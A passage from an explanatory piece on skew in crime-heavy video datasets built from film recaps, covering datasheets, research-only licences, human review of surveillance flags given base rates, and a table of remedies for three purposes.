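None of these corrections is complete, so people who use a dataset or model need to know what skew remains. The datasheet that Bugliarello and colleagues wrote for StoryBench includes a standard question about whether a dataset is representative of a larger set. They answer by listing how they selected videos, such as removing those whose first action lasts less than 1.5 seconds. The builder of a recap dataset could also report how often major crimes occur in it, along with the unit of counting, the reference distribution and the over-representation ratios. This would take little extra work once somebody had done the audit.

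A datasheet can also rule out uses. The StoryBench datasheet forbids using models developed for the benchmark to create deepfakes or disinformation, or for military or surveillance tasks, and says that the data should be used only for research. But the team released its annotations under the Creative Commons license CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use, so the limit to research depends largely on people choosing to respect it. The team also withheld its own video models, a restriction that is harder to get around.

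The research-only statement for M-SyMoN has a similar weakness, because a company can collect the same recaps itself. The company that deploys a model is in a better position to limit its use. It could allow the model to describe visible actions, such as a man reaching into a bag, but not to guess his intentions or recommend calling the police.

If a model judges people's conduct, somebody should review its judgements before anyone acts on them. Review is difficult when the event is rare. Suppose a model monitors bank cameras and wrongly flags one ordinary visit in 1,000. If one visit in a million is a robbery, the model would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real robbery. Reviewers may dismiss the real alarm after dismissing hundreds of false ones, or they may trust the model and send the police after a customer.

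Reviewers could watch the footage before they see the model's output, so that the output doesn't influence what they notice. The company should also check samples that the model didn't flag, to find out what it misses, and record whether it wrongly flags some groups more than others. Reviewers have watched crime films too, so they may share some of the model's biases. Reminding them of this might help, as it did for the television viewers in the experiment by Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn.

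### Choosing remedies for a purpose

A model that interprets stories needs the drama that a security model should treat as rare. The table matches the remedies to three purposes.

| Remedy | Understanding stories | Generating video | Judging real behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film ordinary life | Optional | Useful for everyday scenes | Essential, in the places where the model will work |
| Ask annotators for routine details | Useful for quiet scenes | Useful for realistic actions | Useful, if the footage shows them |
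| Reweight clips | Usually harmful, because the model learns less from key events | Useful when prompts leave the event open | Useful if there are enough ordinary clips |
| Remove crimes | Harmful | Suitable for material the model should never produce | Harmful, because the model must recognize crimes |
| Label the source | Useful, with genre, country and period | Useful for separating film style from realism | Essential if the training data includes fiction |
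| Train on people's judgements | Useful for explaining guilt and blame | Useful for deciding which requests to refuse | Essential if the model rates conduct |
| Correct who appears | Not applicable | Useful, with a stated target for each occupation | Not applicable; use paired tests instead |
| Publish a datasheet | State which stories and countries dominate | State who and what the data over-represents | State which settings and groups the data lacks |
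| Require human review | Seldom necessary | Useful for videos presented as factual | Essential before anyone acts against a person |
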